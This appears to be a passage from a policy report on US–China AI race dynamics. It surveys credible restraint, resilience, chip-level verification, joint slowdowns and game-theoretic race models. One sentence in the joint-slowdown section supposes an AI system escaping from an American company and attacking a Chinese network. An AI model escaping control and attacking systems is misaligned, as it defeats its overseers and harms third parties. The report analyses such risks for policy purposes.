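Kreps's argument also addresses only uncertainty, but the commitment problem can cause a war even when there is no uncertainty. A follower has a stronger reason to attack if it knows exactly when it will become helpless than if it has to guess.

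### Promising restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper claims that this strategy deserves comparison with the others, but not that it is the best.

The best argument for a promise of restraint is that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. To fear for its survival, the rival must believe that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that Americans would use it to destroy or subjugate other countries. If it gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. Convincing it that the last is only 20 percent likely would cut this to 5 percent, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. The promise also has to hold only until the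 rival catches up or finds other protection.

The difficulty is that a promise made today may not bind a country that has become far more powerful, or one with a different president. Patell and Guest therefore ask which costs could make a promise believable:

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Why a rival might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making models follow rules | An aggressive leader would also pay |
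| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Running that research for years | An aggressive leader would also pay |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | A dominant leader may not care |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | Domination may be worth more than the assets |

Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to any leader, and that an aggressive leader also expects to gain 50 by dominating its rival. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to reassure the rival, and an aggressive one would pay up to 70. The rival therefore can't tell them apart by a payment that is lost whatever the leader does next, because an aggressive leader would make any such payment that a restrained one would. A deposit of 60 that the leader loses if it attacks would work better, since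 an aggressive leader would lose more than it gained by dominating the rival. But if AI raised the value of domination to 500, the same deposit would be too small.

Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. A dominant United States might try to capture the chips first, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today.

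They also propose measures that would be easier to adopt:

- **Model specifications:** Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. But anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply undo much of this training, and a rival would still worry about models it had never heard of.
- **Secret weapons programmes:** The Pentagon could stop using a waiver that limits reports on its most secret programmes to a handful of members of Congress. Announcing this for AI weapons might alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.
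- **War powers:** Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. A bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might miss a strike that machines completed in an afternoon.

More ambitiously, engineers might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The coded locks that states already put on nuclear weapons don't do this, because they stop unauthorised officers but not the government that holds the codes. To be reassured, a rival would need to know that the government couldn't remove the restriction or use AI to design another weapon without it.

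Most measures a government might adopt now are too weak to restrain a dominant power. They may still be useful with a rival that doubts whether domination is possible, especially if the leader combines several.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when changes in the superpowers' forces helped stabilize their rivalry.

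Unlike a promise, resilience doesn't depend on a rival's trust, and it is useful whether the United States stays ahead or falls behind. It can also remove most of the incentive for sabotage. An attack might delay the leader by six months if its research runs at one site, but by only two weeks if it can move the work elsewhere in that time. In the second case, a follower seven months behind would gain almost nothing from the attack and would still risk a war.

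The main objection to the leader strengthening its defences is that the rival may depend on the leader being vulnerable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, works only if AI projects stay open to sabotage, so a leader that protects its data centres undermines it. If the leader can also defeat the rival's new weapons, it may appear to be preparing to attack without fear of retaliation.

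The leader can reduce this problem by choosing what to protect. Backup power for hospitals and backup communications for the government would help it survive an attack but would not help it much in starting a war. Missile defences are more threatening because they could stop the few weapons a rival had left after the leader's first strike.

### Checking limits through the chips

A rival would need less faith in the leader's intentions if it could check what the leader's computers were doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor that would be sealed inside each AI chip's protective casing. It could prove that the chip had followed agreed rules, and some versions could also stop the chip from breaking them. This would help with both dangers, because states could use it to enforce safety standards as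 well as limits on military use.

China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust a device the other designed. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that each side supply its own processor, and that the device lock if the two processors give different results. Each side could also build the sealed casing for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make the casing hard to open.

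Inspectors would also have to check the factories. If they examine one finished device in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one if 1,000 devices have been tampered with, about a 10 percent chance if 100 have, and a 0.1 percent chance if only one has. Spot checks would therefore work much better against a large secret training project than against theft, since one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

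The technology isn't ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several years to develop. The world also already has large stocks of ordinary AI chips that a state could hide. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors might have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They would prefer states and companies to agree on markings or special hardware that make military systems recognisable.

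### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower race in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

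Slowing down together would give both sides more time for safety work while preserving their relative positions, but the follower may object to staying behind. If both countries halve their pace, a follower that is seven months behind will need fourteen months to reach today's leading level. The capability gap will be the same size, but the follower will remain inferior for twice as long. If only the leader halves its pace, the follower will catch up after fourteen months, provided it can maintain its own speed with fewer American models to learn from.

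The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, but not to slow AI development. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September that the two sides would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, for example, a warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the incident for an attack by Washington.

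On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. But he also expected the two countries to keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Neither the warning channel nor the exchange of methods would limit how fast either country builds its models.

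Two RAND studies explain why stronger agreements are hard to reach. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. If the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk, both accelerate. If the risk outweighs the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

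Suppose that finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 4, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. This raises the expected value of the race to that country by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If an accelerated AGI would do 2 worth of harm to each country, accelerating alone adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of expected harm, so each country accelerates. Their odds then return to 50 percent, and both are worse off by 2 than if neither had accelerated. If the harm is 5, accelerating alone adds 4 of expected harm, and neither country wants to accelerate first. But a country whose rival is already accelerating would still join in, because holding back would lower its expected harm by only 1 and lower the race's expected value to it by 1.8.

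*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would do best by cooperating but would end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the analysis includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Both studies therefore suggest that evidence of a common danger could do more than goodwill to bring about an agreement.

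### Does a larger lead leave more room for safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) directly addresses how the size of a lead affects caution, which the two RAND studies do little to explain. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

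Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as *s* × *e* is no greater than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

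*s* = Δ / *e*

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 60 percent, and raising the lead to 0.5 as well removes it.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that openness makes races safer. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent when both teams know both. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those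 who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. In that paper's model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead makes victory much more likely. Kreps's openness may therefore help least if a small lead in AGI could be decisive.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which the follower can gamble. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and can deploy it early or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

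A simplified example shows why the follower's position matters. Suppose a follower is sure to lose if it waits, and that the harm to it is 0.6 from losing and 1 from a disaster. If deploying early gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so it deploys early. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5 percent, with the same risk of disaster, its expected harm is 0.65, so it waits. A follower that catches up may get the same 30 percent chance of winning with only a 2 percent chance of disaster, because it understands the technology better.

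In the full model, under certain assumptions about accident rates and the speed of progress, a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the follower's older technology still works fairly well. If enmity is lower or the older technology works less well, a tie is riskier. If both are low enough, nobody deploys the technology until it is safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the dangerous middle case, in which the follower is too far behind to win safely but close enough to win by taking risks.

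Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, the follower holds back when deploying its most powerful technology carries an 18 percent chance of disaster, but deploys it when the chance falls to 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to share their results only once they can make a technology much safer. In another draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up one dangerous technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate.

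### A lead that is both safe and frightening

These models leave out preventive attack, so they can make a wide lead look safer than it is. The table below adds it to Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with an enmity of 1 and invented chances of attack:

| Size of lead | Risk of accident | Risk of attack | Risk of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

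The middle lead is safest in this example because a wider one raises the risk of attack more than it lowers the risk of an accident. If promises and inspections halved the chance of attack, the widest lead would become the safest, with a total risk of 25 percent against 43 percent for the middle lead. If the two sides instead reduced their enmity to 0.6, the middle lead would allow the leader to eliminate the risk of an accident, leaving only the 10 percent risk of attack. The exact numbers matter little, but the example shows that a leader can often gain more by reducing fear and enmity than by adjusting the size of its lead. Stafford and colleagues also find that greater enmity never makes a race safer, whereas closing or widening the gap can make it either safer or more dangerous.

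A wide lead over China may also do little for safety if American companies are racing one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second-best team, even if that team is in the same country. The best American models are months ahead of Chinese ones but typically hold the top place for only weeks, so an American company that slowed down for safety would lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce this pressure. Merging the leading American companies into one national project would give its engineers more time, but Beijing might see it as the bid for dominance it fears most.
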